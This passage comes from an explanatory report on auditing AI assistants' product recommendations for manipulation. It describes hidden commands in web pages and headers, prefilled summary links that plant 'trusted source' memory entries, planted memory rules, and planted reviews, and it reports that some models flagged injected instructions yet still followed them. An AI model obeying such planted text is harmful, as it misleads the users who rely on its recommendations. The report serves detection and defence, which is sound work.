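| Plain text with the page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4%. The 8% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to small models, but the 0.2% to 1.1% for formats that keep the page's structure is an average over all 13 models.

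Khodayari and colleagues think structure helps because the code marks a sentence as part of a comment or a hidden element, while in plain text it looks like part of the article. The failed runs complicate this explanation, because a model that could not handle a long page could not follow the instructions in it. The snapshot is better evidence, since few runs failed and models still followed the instructions much less often than with plain text. Another possible reason is that headers are included only in the full server response, so some instructions may never have reached the model in the other formats.

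The closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, flagged the injected instruction in 25% of runs, and the small models flagged it in 5%. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction and still followed it.

These rates are weak evidence about recommendations. The task was to summarise one page, and most of the instructions asked for something conspicuous, such as nonsense or a change of language. A model that does not follow an instruction to fill its summary with random numbers might still follow one to move a vendor up a list of five, because that interferes less with the task. A shopping assistant might also be harder to manipulate, because it reads many pages and the others offer competing evidence.

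### Buttons that write to memory

An instruction can also reach the model through a link. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prewritten prompt, so one click opens the assistant with the prompt already in the message box. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's blog opens the assistant with a request to summarise the article and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

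Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies when it reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email. The companies were all real businesses, spread across 14 industries including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts merely named the company's website as a good source, while the most aggressive ones inserted full marketing copy into memory. Free software for adding the buttons was available, and its makers advertised it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

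These figures count attempts. An emailed link changes a recommendation only if the recipient clicks it, the assistant saves the entry, and the entry affects a later answer. Microsoft gave no success rate for any of these steps. It demonstrated the method on a fictional website, which then appeared in the assistant's memory as a trusted source. It wrote that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

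Microsoft counted 31 companies that use such buttons, but its count covers only links in email, so the true number may well be higher. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at more than 50, but that is apparently the number of prompts.

A prefilled link puts its command in the user's own message, so the model identifies the text's role correctly and is mistaken only about who wrote it. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) sets out a sensible rule that an assistant should save a memory only if the user's typed request asks for it, and never because an uploaded document does. But a link that asks the assistant to remember a company gets past this defence unless the assistant can distinguish prefilled text from typed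 text.

### After the instruction is in memory

A command in memory can affect many more answers than a command in a page, which affects only the answers for which the assistant retrieves that page. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that an assistant receives its memory as trusted context, so a planted entry influences every request that recalls it while it exists. The entry may also no longer look like a command, since "This vendor is a reliable source" reads like a preference the user once expressed.

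*MemHarmBench* (2026) tested agents in four configurations after they had stored planted rules. In 55.71% of eligible cases, the agent adopted the rule and completed its task, and the judge noticed nothing unusual. Agents kept and followed a rule more often when it was relevant to their task. They sometimes followed it even when other cues suggested that it didn't apply, though less often. In another version, the instruction was in an image on a web page, and agents still acted on it after the page was gone. An auditor may therefore find the effect in memory when the original source no longer exists.

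*Bad Memory* (2026) describes a test closer to shopping, in which the experimenters planted a rule in an agent's memory files telling it always to recommend an American Express card in answers about finance. Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, identified the rule as a likely injection and ignored it. It noticed that the rule was in a file for general behaviour, contradicted a rule in another file about neutrality between brands, and used urgent wording to stress its importance. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule remained for later conversations. This one published example doesn't show how often models catch such rules, and a rule without the urgent wording might have been harder to spot.

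### What developers' tests cover

Anthropic and OpenAI publish results on prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. Both use attacks from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to redirect AI agents with text hidden in the material the agents were working on. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

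The results for Opus 5 and Astra aren't comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while OpenAI left Astra's switched on.

For a shopper, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is more relevant than the chance over 15, because the assistant normally reads a page once for each question. Anthropic puts it at 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

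1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice the 20.0% that Anthropic measured, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few scenarios. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even more between settings. According to VentureBeat, an attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

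Neither system card reports a test of hidden commands meant to change a recommendation. Attackers in the Gray Swan tests tried to steal or destroy data, compromise systems and make unauthorised payments. A model that resists those attacks may still follow a hidden command to rank one vendor above another, because ranking vendors looks like part of the task, while sending the user's emails to a stranger obviously isn't.

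Anthropic's strongest safeguard setting combines probes that look for instructions in incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In 129 browsing scenarios, it reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.7% of attempts to none. The probes might also catch a command to promote a vendor, but if the only result is a biased sentence in an answer, there is no action for the classifier to block.

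Google has published less. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements without absolute success rates. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). To find out whether a hidden command affected a recommendation, an auditor therefore has to test that command on the model that made the recommendation.

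### Checking pages and links

The auditor should check every place from which text could have reached the model. Each of these places also contains harmless material that can look suspicious.

| Where to look | What to do | Harmless material that may look similar |
|---|---|---|
| The page | Compare the raw code with what a browser displays | Image descriptions, closed menus, text for screen readers |
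| Response headers | Read any non-standard fields that mention AI | Notices against copying or training |
| Links and buttons | Decode any text that the link would put in the message box | A request for a summary and nothing else |
| Stored memory | List the entries and trace each one to a conversation | Preferences that the user really stated |
| The account | Repeat the request in a fresh account | Differences in country, plan or settings |

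For the first two checks, the auditor needs the server's complete response, including its headers and code, and a copy of the page as the browser displays it. A simple program can then list all the text that is in the code but not on the screen. Reading the whole list is better than searching it for known phrases, because a search would miss instructions worded differently, as Khodayari and colleagues' method does. The auditor should also look at images that contain text.

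Some websites send different pages to different visitors. Requesting a page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of the assistant's crawler, may reveal this. Identical copies don't rule it out, because a website can recognise the real crawler by its network address.

Finding a command doesn't prove that the model obeyed it or even received it, since many assistants discard headers and comments before the model reads the page. To test whether the command had an effect, the auditor runs the question at least 20 times with the saved page unchanged and 20 times with only the command removed. Outsiders rarely know which format the assistant uses, so the test is worth repeating with plain text and with HTML. If the vendor appears equally often with and without the command, the command probably isn't why it appears, though the publisher still tried to manipulate the answer.

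The auditor should copy a suspicious button's link rather than click it, because a click could add the entry to the auditor's own memory. The text for the assistant usually follows "q=" or "prompt=" in the address, and any URL decoder can make it readable. Microsoft suggests looking for terms such as "remember", "trusted source" and "in future conversations". It also provides searches that let organisations find such links in their email and Teams messages and see who clicked them. These searches go back at most 30 days, so they may miss links clicked earlier.

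### Checking memory

An auditor who suspects that an assistant's memory contains planted instructions should save a copy of the stored entries before changing anything. Entries that call a company trusted, authoritative or the best choice are worth checking, especially if the user doesn't remember saying so. If the assistant shows which conversation an entry came from, the first message in that conversation may still contain the text that a link inserted.

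The earlier comparison of the original account, the same account with memory off and a new account shows whether something stored in the account matters. To test a particular entry in the memory list, the auditor deletes only that entry and asks the question again. If the vendor appeared in 16 of 20 answers before the deletion and 3 of 20 afterwards, the fall is 65 percentage points (95% interval 42 to 88), so the entry almost certainly contributed. If the vendor still appears as often but is rare in the new account, the cause may be a past chat, a standing instruction or a memory that the list doesn't show.

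One normal answer doesn't show that an assistant's memory is free of planted instructions. In the *Bad Memory* example, Claude ignored the planted rule but left it in the file, where another model, or Claude in a later conversation, could have followed it.

Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it recommended something. The reply may reveal a stored preference, but a reply that reveals none is only weak evidence that none exists. Khan and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences can differ from its actual choices, and an assistant can always produce plausible reasons for choosing a well-known product.

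The user is often the best source for where a memory entry came from. An architect may have told the assistant months ago that the firm trusts a certain vendor, in which case the entry is what the architect wanted. If the architect instead remembers clicking a summary button on the vendor's blog, the auditor can look for that page, decode the button's link and compare the decoded text with the entry.

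## Reaching a verdict on one recommendation and an estimate for many

Running every available test on one surprising answer could easily take an auditor a week. The order matters because some evidence soon disappears and a quick test can make a slow one unnecessary. If the vendor appears just as often with web search switched off, the auditor has little reason to begin by testing 26 retrieved pages one at a time.

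### The order of the tests

For the architect's question about proposal software, a sensible order is:

1. Save the answer, the stored memories and every page the search returned, then repeat the question at least 20 times.
2. Ask again with memory off, and in a new account.
3. Ask again with search off.
4. Give the saved pages to the model through an API and check that it names the vendor about as often as the consumer product does.
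5. Remove the suspect pages together, then narrow the search to the ones that matter.
6. Edit those pages: strip hidden text, take out disputed claims, and mask or swap names.
7. Find out who published the pages, who paid for them and whether their claims are true.

The fourth step is easy to skip. If the vendor appears in 60% of the consumer product's answers but only 5% of the replays, the replays lack whatever caused the recommendation, which might be the account's memory, a different model or a page that the auditor failed to save. The auditor then can't learn anything about the original answer by removing pages from the replays.

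The auditor can ask another assistant at any point, but its answer is weak evidence. Two assistants may agree because the vendor is good or because both retrieved the same planted list.

The table shows the result to expect from each cause acting alone. "Falls" means the vendor appears clearly less often, and "stays" means it appears about as often as before.

| Cause | Remove suspect pages | Mask names | Strip hidden text | Clear memory | Search off | Another assistant |
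|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest review | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays if it finds the same page |
| Planted review | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls | Stays if it finds the same page |
| Well-known website | Falls | Falls if the mask covers the website's name | Stays | Stays | Falls | Varies |
| Command hidden in a page | Falls | Stays if the command gets the same mask | Falls | Stays | Falls | Varies |
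| Planted memory entry | Stays | Falls | Stays | Falls | Stays | Falls |
| Familiar brand | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Varies |
| Planted text learned in training | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Varies |

Honest and planted reviews have identical rows because the model receives the same kind of text from both. A familiar brand and one promoted by planted training text also have identical rows. More runs would not separate either pair. Several causes often act together, so a vendor may fall partway in several tests.

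### Cause and deception

A verdict of manipulation therefore needs two findings, and either can be true without the other. The first, from an experiment, is that some input changed the answer. The second, from evidence outside the experiment, is that the input was deceptive because it hid its author or funding, contained invented claims, or instructed the model without the user's knowledge.

| | Auditor shows deception | Auditor does not show deception |
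|---|---|---|
| Removing the input changes the answer | Manipulated recommendation | Influence from an honest or unexplained source |
| Removing it makes no measurable difference | Attempted manipulation | No finding |

A manipulation attempt that makes no measurable difference is still worth reporting to the search company, since the same page may work on another question. There may also have been too few runs to detect an effect.

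An assistant's answer can mislead even when its source is honest, for example by leaving out a reviewer's disclosure of sponsorship. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) describes a program that checks whether an answer reports a source's material relationship to what it discusses, as well as whether the source supports the answer's words. The paper's tests show only that the program follows its own rules. The paper acknowledges that estimating how often assistants omit such relationships would take independent human labels and paired tests of answers. An auditor who finds such an omission should attribute it to the assistant, not the reviewer.

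### A worked case

Suppose a small vendor of proposal software appears in 60 of 100 runs with the saved pages. The auditor replaces one favourable review with the next page in the search results, and the vendor then appears in 25 of 100 runs. The difference and its 95% confidence interval are

0.60 − 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.35 ± 0.13

The review therefore raised the vendor's probability of being recommended by 35 percentage points, with an interval of about 22 to 48. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large.

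It is also more likely than not that the single recommendation the architect received depended on the review. Without the review, about 25 of 100 runs would have named the vendor, so at least 35 of the 60 recommendations, or 58%, depended on it. The interval is too wide for the auditor to make a stronger claim.

The other 25 recommendations need a different explanation. If the vendor appears in only 2 of 100 runs with search off, the model prior can't explain most of them, so the auditor should look at the remaining pages.

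None of these numbers shows who wrote the review. The author may be an architect who bought the software and has blogged about such tools for ten years, in which case an honest source influenced the assistant. If the website's operator confirms that the vendor paid for the review, and the page doesn't mention the payment, the recommendation was manipulated. Often the author will have no traceable history and the operator won't reply. The report should then state that the review caused most of the recommendations and that its author and funding are unknown. A larger effect wouldn't make the review more suspicious, because a good, honest review of a little-known product should also have a large effect.

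The 35 points also apply only to searches that return the review. If the live search returns it 40% of the time, and the other pages are similar, deleting the review from the web would lower the vendor's overall rate by about 14 points.

### When removing one page misleads

Removing pages one at a time can miss a page that influenced the recommendation. If the vendor planted two posts that make the same claim, and the model names the vendor 60% of the time whether it reads one or both, removing either post alone doesn't change the rate. The result is different when a list article supplies the vendor's name, the vendor's own page supplies the price, and the model recommends the vendor only when it has both. Removing either page then stops the recommendation.

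| Pages the model receives | Two posts with the same claim | A name on one page, a price on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only page A | 60% | 10% |
| Only page B | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Removing just one of the duplicate posts changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Removing either the page with the name or the page with the price lowers the vendor's rate by 50 points. Adding the two effects would give 100 points, although the pages together raised the rate by only 50.

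*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of duplicates in which one is an attack. A model reads a command to output a certain date as the release date of a television series, and an honest sentence that gives the same date. Removing the command hardly changes the answer, because the honest sentence is enough to produce it.

One solution is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a page adds over every order in which the pages could arrive. For two pages, the value of page A is

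½ × [(A alone − neither) + (both − B alone)]

This gives each page 25 points in both columns, and the values add up to the full 50. But two opposite situations have the same score. An auditor with only two suspect pages should report all four rates, which show whether the pages duplicate or complement each other.

Duplicates also occur in live answers. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network of accounts that publishes promotional articles for paying clients in China. They asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant to rank road-bike brands. In two of three runs, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with one of the network's clients as king. An article by a network account and one on the car website PCauto both contained this hierarchy and shared a passage of 2,630 characters. Wenxin cited both articles in one run and only PCauto's in the other. It would probably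 have made the same claim even if the network's article had been deleted. Tang and colleagues could not establish which article supplied the claim or which had copied the other.

### Tracing an answer through many pages

An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every possible set of pages, and the number of sets doubles with each added page. In Chen and Koudas's replay of home-internet questions, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average. An exact calculation for 26 pages would need results for 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million. Removing one page at a time needs only 27 sets, including the original, or 540 runs at 20 runs per set.

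Researchers call this problem context attribution and have developed several shortcuts. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results to give each passage a weight. According to *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), ContextCite needs full access to the model's output probabilities. An auditor of a consumer assistant doesn't have that access and has to count answers over repeated runs instead.

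Wang and colleagues find the most influential pages by scoring them in groups. To pick three of 24 pages, their method would divide them into six groups of four, score each group and keep the top three groups. It would then split each remaining group in half and repeat until three single pages remained. That takes 18 group scores, though each score may need many runs of the model. In one test on factual questions, the method found 89% of the malicious texts that the researchers had inserted. It has not been shown to do as well on product recommendations, where dozens of pages may praise the same few brands.

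More accurate attribution takes longer. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM takes hundreds of seconds to trace one answer. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that removing one text at a time is a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate than Shapley values. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all the one-at-a-time results at once, but a faster calculation would still miss duplicate pages.

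The easiest method is to ask the model which pages it relied on. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat this by planting instructions that make the model cite the wrong texts. The model's answer is therefore least reliable when someone has manipulated the recommendation, which is what an auditor most needs to detect.

### Results that change during the test

A before-and-after comparison on the live web can show an effect where there is none. Chen and Koudas's replays differed even within a day, so the vendor may disappear because the search returned other pages. Using saved pages removes this problem, but if the auditor runs the original pages in the morning and the edited ones in the afternoon, and the assistant's developer updates the model at noon, the update would look like an effect of the edit.

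Sielinski describes a related problem within a single batch. Citation patterns can shift between the early and late questions, most likely because similar questions cluster in the list. The usual confidence intervals are then too narrow. The auditor can guard against both problems by mixing the original and edited versions in random order.

### Claims the model has already learned

Page removal fails differently when the model has already learned the page's content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using three open-weight models and a set of cybersecurity questions. They trained the models further on known documents so that they knew exactly what the models had been taught. For each of 1,987 questions, they combined three passages from those documents with three from documents not used in that training.

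Four attribution methods were tested on distinguishing passages that contributed through the text in front of the model from passages that repeated something it had learned. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, with a best result of 52%. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked as important. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

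Trinh and colleagues had to adapt the methods, which normally produce a score rather than a label for the source. The extra training is also only a stand-in for the much larger process in which a model first learns about brands. But the difficulty extends beyond this study, because deleting a page from a model's input does not delete what the model learned from an earlier copy.

Suppose a vendor planted dozens of reviews in 2024 and a developer collected them as training text. In 2026, an auditor removes the surviving copies from the search results, and the assistant recommends the vendor as often as before. The reviews may still be influencing the recommendations through the training text, so the auditor could be wrong to conclude that they had no effect or that the vendor is simply a well-known brand.

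An auditor can partly check this by asking an older model whose training data ended before the campaign began. If the older model rarely names the vendor and its successor often does, text from the years in between may be responsible. But that text would include honest coverage too, and the two models will differ in other ways. The developer could search its training data for the reviews, but an outsider usually can't. The auditor should then conclude that the model's prior explains the recommendation and that the prior's origin is unknown.

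### A formula for the affected share

A verdict on one recommendation does not show how common the problem is. The affected share is the proportion of answers that recommend a company only because of manipulative material. It depends on two quantities:

affected share = e × d

Here e, the exposure rate, is the chance that the assistant reads manipulative material while answering, and d, the effect, is the chance that the material changes the answer once read. If the review in the worked case was a disguised paid advertisement, e is 40%, d is 35%, and the affected share for that question is 14%.

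Across many questions, d must be averaged only over the answers in which exposure occurs. Suppose half of all questions concern obscure products, with an exposure rate of 10% and an effect of 80%. The other half concern famous products, with no exposure and an effect of 20%. Multiplying the overall averages gives 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, but the true share is 4%. The error matters because manipulators have good reason to prefer markets where the model's recommendations are easy to change.

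### An estimate for hidden instructions

Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about 8 pages per million in their crawl, and models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they read the pages as plain text. If an assistant read 26 pages drawn at random from that crawl, the affected share would be

26 × 8/1,000,000 × 0.039 ≈ 0.000008

or about 8 answers per million. The instructions meant to manipulate reputation, a minority of the total, were on 1,257 pages across all three of the study's data sources. Even if every one of those pages had come from the crawl, that would be about one page per million, and the same calculation gives about one answer per million.

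These figures are tiny, but they aren't an upper bound. A crawl counts each page once, however often searches return it. Somebody who hides a command in a page about proposal software presumably also tries to make the page rank well for questions on that subject. If such pages turn up in shopping searches 1,000 times as often as in the crawl, one answer per million becomes one per thousand. The keyword search also missed politely worded commands, and the models were summarising pages, not ranking vendors. Commands that reach an assistant through a prefilled link or stored memory don't appear in a crawl.

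The figures aren't a lower bound either, since many assistants probably discard the instructions in HTTP headers. The calculation mainly shows that the crawl can't settle the question.

### An estimate for planted pages

Researchers know much more about the effect of planted pages than about exposure to them. Luo and Chen's fooled rate can serve directly as d, because the models never named the invented brands after reading unaltered pages. The exposure rates in the table, however, are assumptions.

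| Planted pages the assistant reads | Effect | Share at 1% exposure | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, below first place | 4% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One, in first place | 27% | 0.27% | 1.35% | 5.4% |
| Three at the top, average of 12 models | 42.7% | 0.43% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Three at the top, most vulnerable model | 73.8% | 0.74% | 3.7% | 14.8% |

The 4% and 27% are the highest rates from tests of six open-weight models on digital products. With 5% exposure and a 27% effect, the affected share is 1.35%, but the shares in the table range from 0.04% to 14.8%. Exposure means something different in each row, and having three planted pages at the top should be rarer than having one.

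Real brands need a further adjustment because an assistant may recommend them even without planted pages. An invented brand starts from zero, but if the assistant already names a famous brand in 90% of answers, planted pages can add at most 10 percentage points.

### What audits of live answers have measured

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring exposure to paid articles. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They searched for the other clients those accounts had promoted, found more accounts that promoted the same clients, and repeated the process. They mapped a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The accounts imitate news outlets or experts, but the median account on the video platform Bilibili has nine followers, so the articles can hardly be meant for subscribers.

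In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Wenxin, ten questions. Nine of the questions covered product categories in which the network promotes a client. The answers to those nine cited 1,580 distinct pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network's share of these pages depends on how strictly one attributes pages to it.

| Reason for attributing a page to the network | All assistants | Wenxin | Gemini | ChatGPT |
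|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network account published it | 4.5% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Or it carries a matching title or byline | 7.2% | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| Or it names the client | 20% | 38% | 18% | 16% |

The strict figure misses copies on other websites, and the broad one includes genuine coverage of the client. Wenxin cited most of the pages counted in the strict figure, largely because it often draws on Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network is active. The overall 4.5% is therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT users.

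These percentages aren't values of e. Tang and colleagues chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so the average shopping question probably has less exposure to this network. But they mapped only one network, and they counted only the pages that the assistants cited, not all the pages they read. The percentages are also shares of pages, not of answers. Suppose each answer cites ten pages and 4.5% of all cited pages are planted. The share of answers that cite a planted page could then range from 4.5%, if the planted pages are concentrated in as few answers as possible, to 45%, if each is in a different answer.

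Assistants named the client in 59% of answers when a cited page named it, and in 15% otherwise. This 44-point gap is not a reliable estimate of d, because a well-known client is likely to have both more coverage and more recommendations, and the choice of brand may have come before the pages, as in Tannenbaum's data. The cited pages that named a client also included honest ones. Tang and colleagues therefore call the gap an association. In a larger set of 14 clients, they found no relation between how many articles the network had published for a client and how often assistants named it, though 14 clients are too few to rule one out.

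In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise pages optimised for AI search and applied it to pages that Google Search and Gemini returned for 1,000 queries sampled from real users' searches. It flagged 8.9% of the 10,095 pages (8.1% of Google's and 9.1% of Gemini's). Among pages that stated when they were last modified, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 16.4% for 2026. The detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages.

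The detector flags optimised pages whether or not they are deceptive, so it could flag a vendor's clear and truthful price page. Its accuracy on current pages is also uncertain. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged only 3 of 281 unoptimised pages, but all 281 dated from before October 2022, when far fewer pages contained AI-written text. On another set of unoptimised pages, its error rate differed by about 11 percentage points between human-written and AI-written pages. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unoptimised pages in the live audit, the true share of optimised pages would be about 4.6% instead of 8.9%.

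### A study that would measure the share

No published audit combines exposure and effect for the same answers. Such a study would start from questions people ask when they shop. Chu and colleagues sampled queries in proportion to user intent and query length, and a shopping study could do the same for markets, from phones to proposal software. Small markets need enough questions of their own. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that sources varied more between runs for small communities than for large ones.

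The researchers would ask each question in the consumer product at least twice a day, on several days spread over some weeks. For every run they would record the items on the checklist in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*: the product, mode, model, date, locale, account and search setting. They would also need a full list of the pages the model read. The assistant's developer has that list, but outsiders may get only part of it, so the study would work best with the developer's cooperation.

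Investigators who haven't seen the answers would then check every page for planted content and hidden commands. They should count confirmed and suspected cases separately, so that the result is a range. For each answer with a manipulative page, the researchers would rerun the assistant on the saved pages with and without all such pages, replacing the removed pages with the next search results. For similar answers, they should also remove an honest page from the same position, to see how much any page in that position helps the vendor it praises.

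Suppose the true exposure rate is 5% and the average effect is 27 points. A sample of 2,000 questions, with one answer each, would contain about 100 exposed answers. Rerunning each of those 100 questions 20 times with the manipulative pages and 20 times without them would take 4,000 runs. If the measured effects varied between answers with a standard deviation of 40 points, the estimated affected share would be 1.35%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.8%.

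Investigating the pages would take much more work than doing the runs. At 26 pages per answer, 2,000 answers involve up to 52,000 pages, and tracing an author can take hours. The researchers could first use software to flag suspicious pages by looking for copied titles, bursts of posts about one client and accounts that promote unrelated companies. They would then investigate every flagged page and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how much manipulation the software misses.

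Tang and colleagues faced the same problem with hidden accounts. They estimated how many they had missed from how often the same accounts turned up in different searches. They estimated that they had found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that searches for client names could reach. The estimate does not cover accounts that no such search could reach.

To measure the effect of memory, the researchers would need a separate group of volunteers who let them compare answers from the volunteers' accounts with memory on and off. The study would not cover planted text that a model learned in training unless the developer searched its training data.

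## Choosing countermeasures and checking that they work

A filter that catches most manipulated recommendations may not be worth using if it also discards many honest ones. For example, if 1 in 100 of an AI assistant's product recommendations depends on planted pages, a filter that catches 95% of those but also discards two-thirds of the honest recommendations would remove about 70 honest recommendations for every fake one.

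Anyone choosing a countermeasure needs to know how many manipulated recommendations it removes, how many legitimate ones it removes with them, and which companies lose out. A filter that lets through only famous names would stop nearly every invented brand, but also nearly every new company. Most searches probably return no planted pages, so the developer should also test the countermeasure on unaltered results, where it can only do harm.

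### Four defences against planted pages

Luo and Chen tested four defences in FORGE, their experiment in which the top three of ten saved pages promoted an invented brand. The simplest was an extra instruction to the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources, and to rank such brands lower or leave them out.

The instruction raised the fooled rate across the 12 models by 10.5 percentage points, from 42.7% to about 53%. The rate rose by an average of 24 points in the six closed-source models, including from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21% to 51% for GPT-5.4. It fell by an average of 3 points in the six open-weight models.

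Luo and Chen think the instruction makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over. The largest increase, 32 points, was for phones and computers, where models can usually rely on brands they know. Another possible explanation is that the invented brand was on three pages that looked independent, so a model searching for a brand supported by several sources would have found one. The measure may also have counted some warnings as recommendations, because any answer that names the invented brand counts as fooled. Such warnings were rare in the main test, but a sceptical model may be more likely to name a brand to explain why it didn't recommend it.

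Two other defences filtered the finished recommendations. One, the prior filter, kept a brand only if the same model had also named it when asked for five brands without any pages to read. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases but also discarded 68% of the real brands, because a list of five leaves out most of the companies that make a good product.

The agreement filter kept a brand only if it appeared on at least four of the ten pages. This removed 90% of the fakes and 63% of the legitimate recommendations. The threshold worked because the invented brand was on exactly three pages. With a threshold of three, the filter caught only 2% of the fakes and still discarded 49% of the real brands. With a threshold of five, it discarded 74% of the real brands. A manipulator who knew the threshold could get past the filter by planting another page. The filter would also remove an honest restaurant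 reviewed on only one page, and the restaurant could do nothing about it.

The last defence changed the order of the pages before the model read them. Pages from news organisations and brands' own websites came first, then shops and marketplaces, then forums and other sites where anyone can post. The fooled rate of the six open-weight models fell from 50.4% to 42.1%, and the defence filtered out no legitimate recommendations. The new order stopped 219 answers from naming the invented brand but caused 106 others to name it.

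The 106 new failures probably result from how FORGE chose its altered pages. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages regardless of who published them, and by their count only about a third of those pages were on user-written sites. Moving editorial pages up could therefore put an altered page in first place, where it has the most influence. The same defence might work considerably better against a manipulator who can post only on forums, but it would work less well against one who buys articles on news sites.

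To compare the four, suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are fake. The table applies the measured rates to them.

| Defence | Fakes left (of 10) | Legitimate ones left (of 90) | Legitimate ones lost per fake removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | – |
| Sceptical instruction | 12.5 | Not measured | – |
| Prior filter | 0.5 | 29 | 6.4 |
| Agreement filter | 1 | 33 | 6.3 |
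| Editorial pages first | 8.3 | 90 | 0 |

The comparison is approximate, because Luo and Chen tested the prior filter and the new page order on six models and the other defences on all 12. The last column also depends on how common fakes are. If fakes were 1 in 100 instead of 10 in 100, each filter would discard about 70 legitimate recommendations for every fake it removed.

If a developer used the filters to attach warnings to brands instead of deleting them, users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. In the example with 10 fakes, the prior filter would flag about 71 recommendations, and only 13% of those would be fake.

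### Blocking or screening forum posts

Developers could go further than reordering and remove user-written pages altogether. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this on Co-STORM, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes a report. In the attack, the experimenters added about 13 words promoting an invented company or product to the search extract of a forum page that the agent often retrieved. The invented item appeared in 51% of the reports for which Co-STORM retrieved the page and in none of the others.

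Blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, closed off this route. The reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This probably understates the loss, because a language model gave the scores and, as the paper acknowledges, they mainly reflect how well the agent writes. A report can be fluent and relevant but omit a real customer's complaint that would have changed the reader's mind. Blocking also misses forums that are not on the list.

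Some assistants already cite few such pages. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to the eight sites, compared with 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's. These figures cover only citations, so either product may have read more forum posts than it cited.

Screening individual posts would preserve more of the useful ones, but common detectors of suspicious text failed because they look for unpredictable wording, and the planted posts were more predictable than real people's posts. Such a filter would have removed the genuine advice and kept the advertising. Asking a language model to judge every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33% to 61%, depending on the agent, and the paper did not measure how accurate those judgements would be.

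The researchers also checked whether manipulated reports looked unusual. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. This is partly expected, since two reports on one question should be alike, but it means a reader would have little chance of noticing one added company in an otherwise normal report.

### Reducing a preference for familiar websites

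A model may favour familiar websites even when nobody has manipulated anything, so this bias needs a different remedy. Song and colleagues tried three remedies. Without them, five models that had to choose between two equally suitable products chose the one from the preferred website 69% to 96% of the time.

Supplying a missing price reduced that share by 3 to 28 points. This is the most attractive remedy because it gives the model a fact the user asked for. An assistant could get the price from the product page instead of relying on a short search extract. But the remedy works only if the vendor publishes the price.

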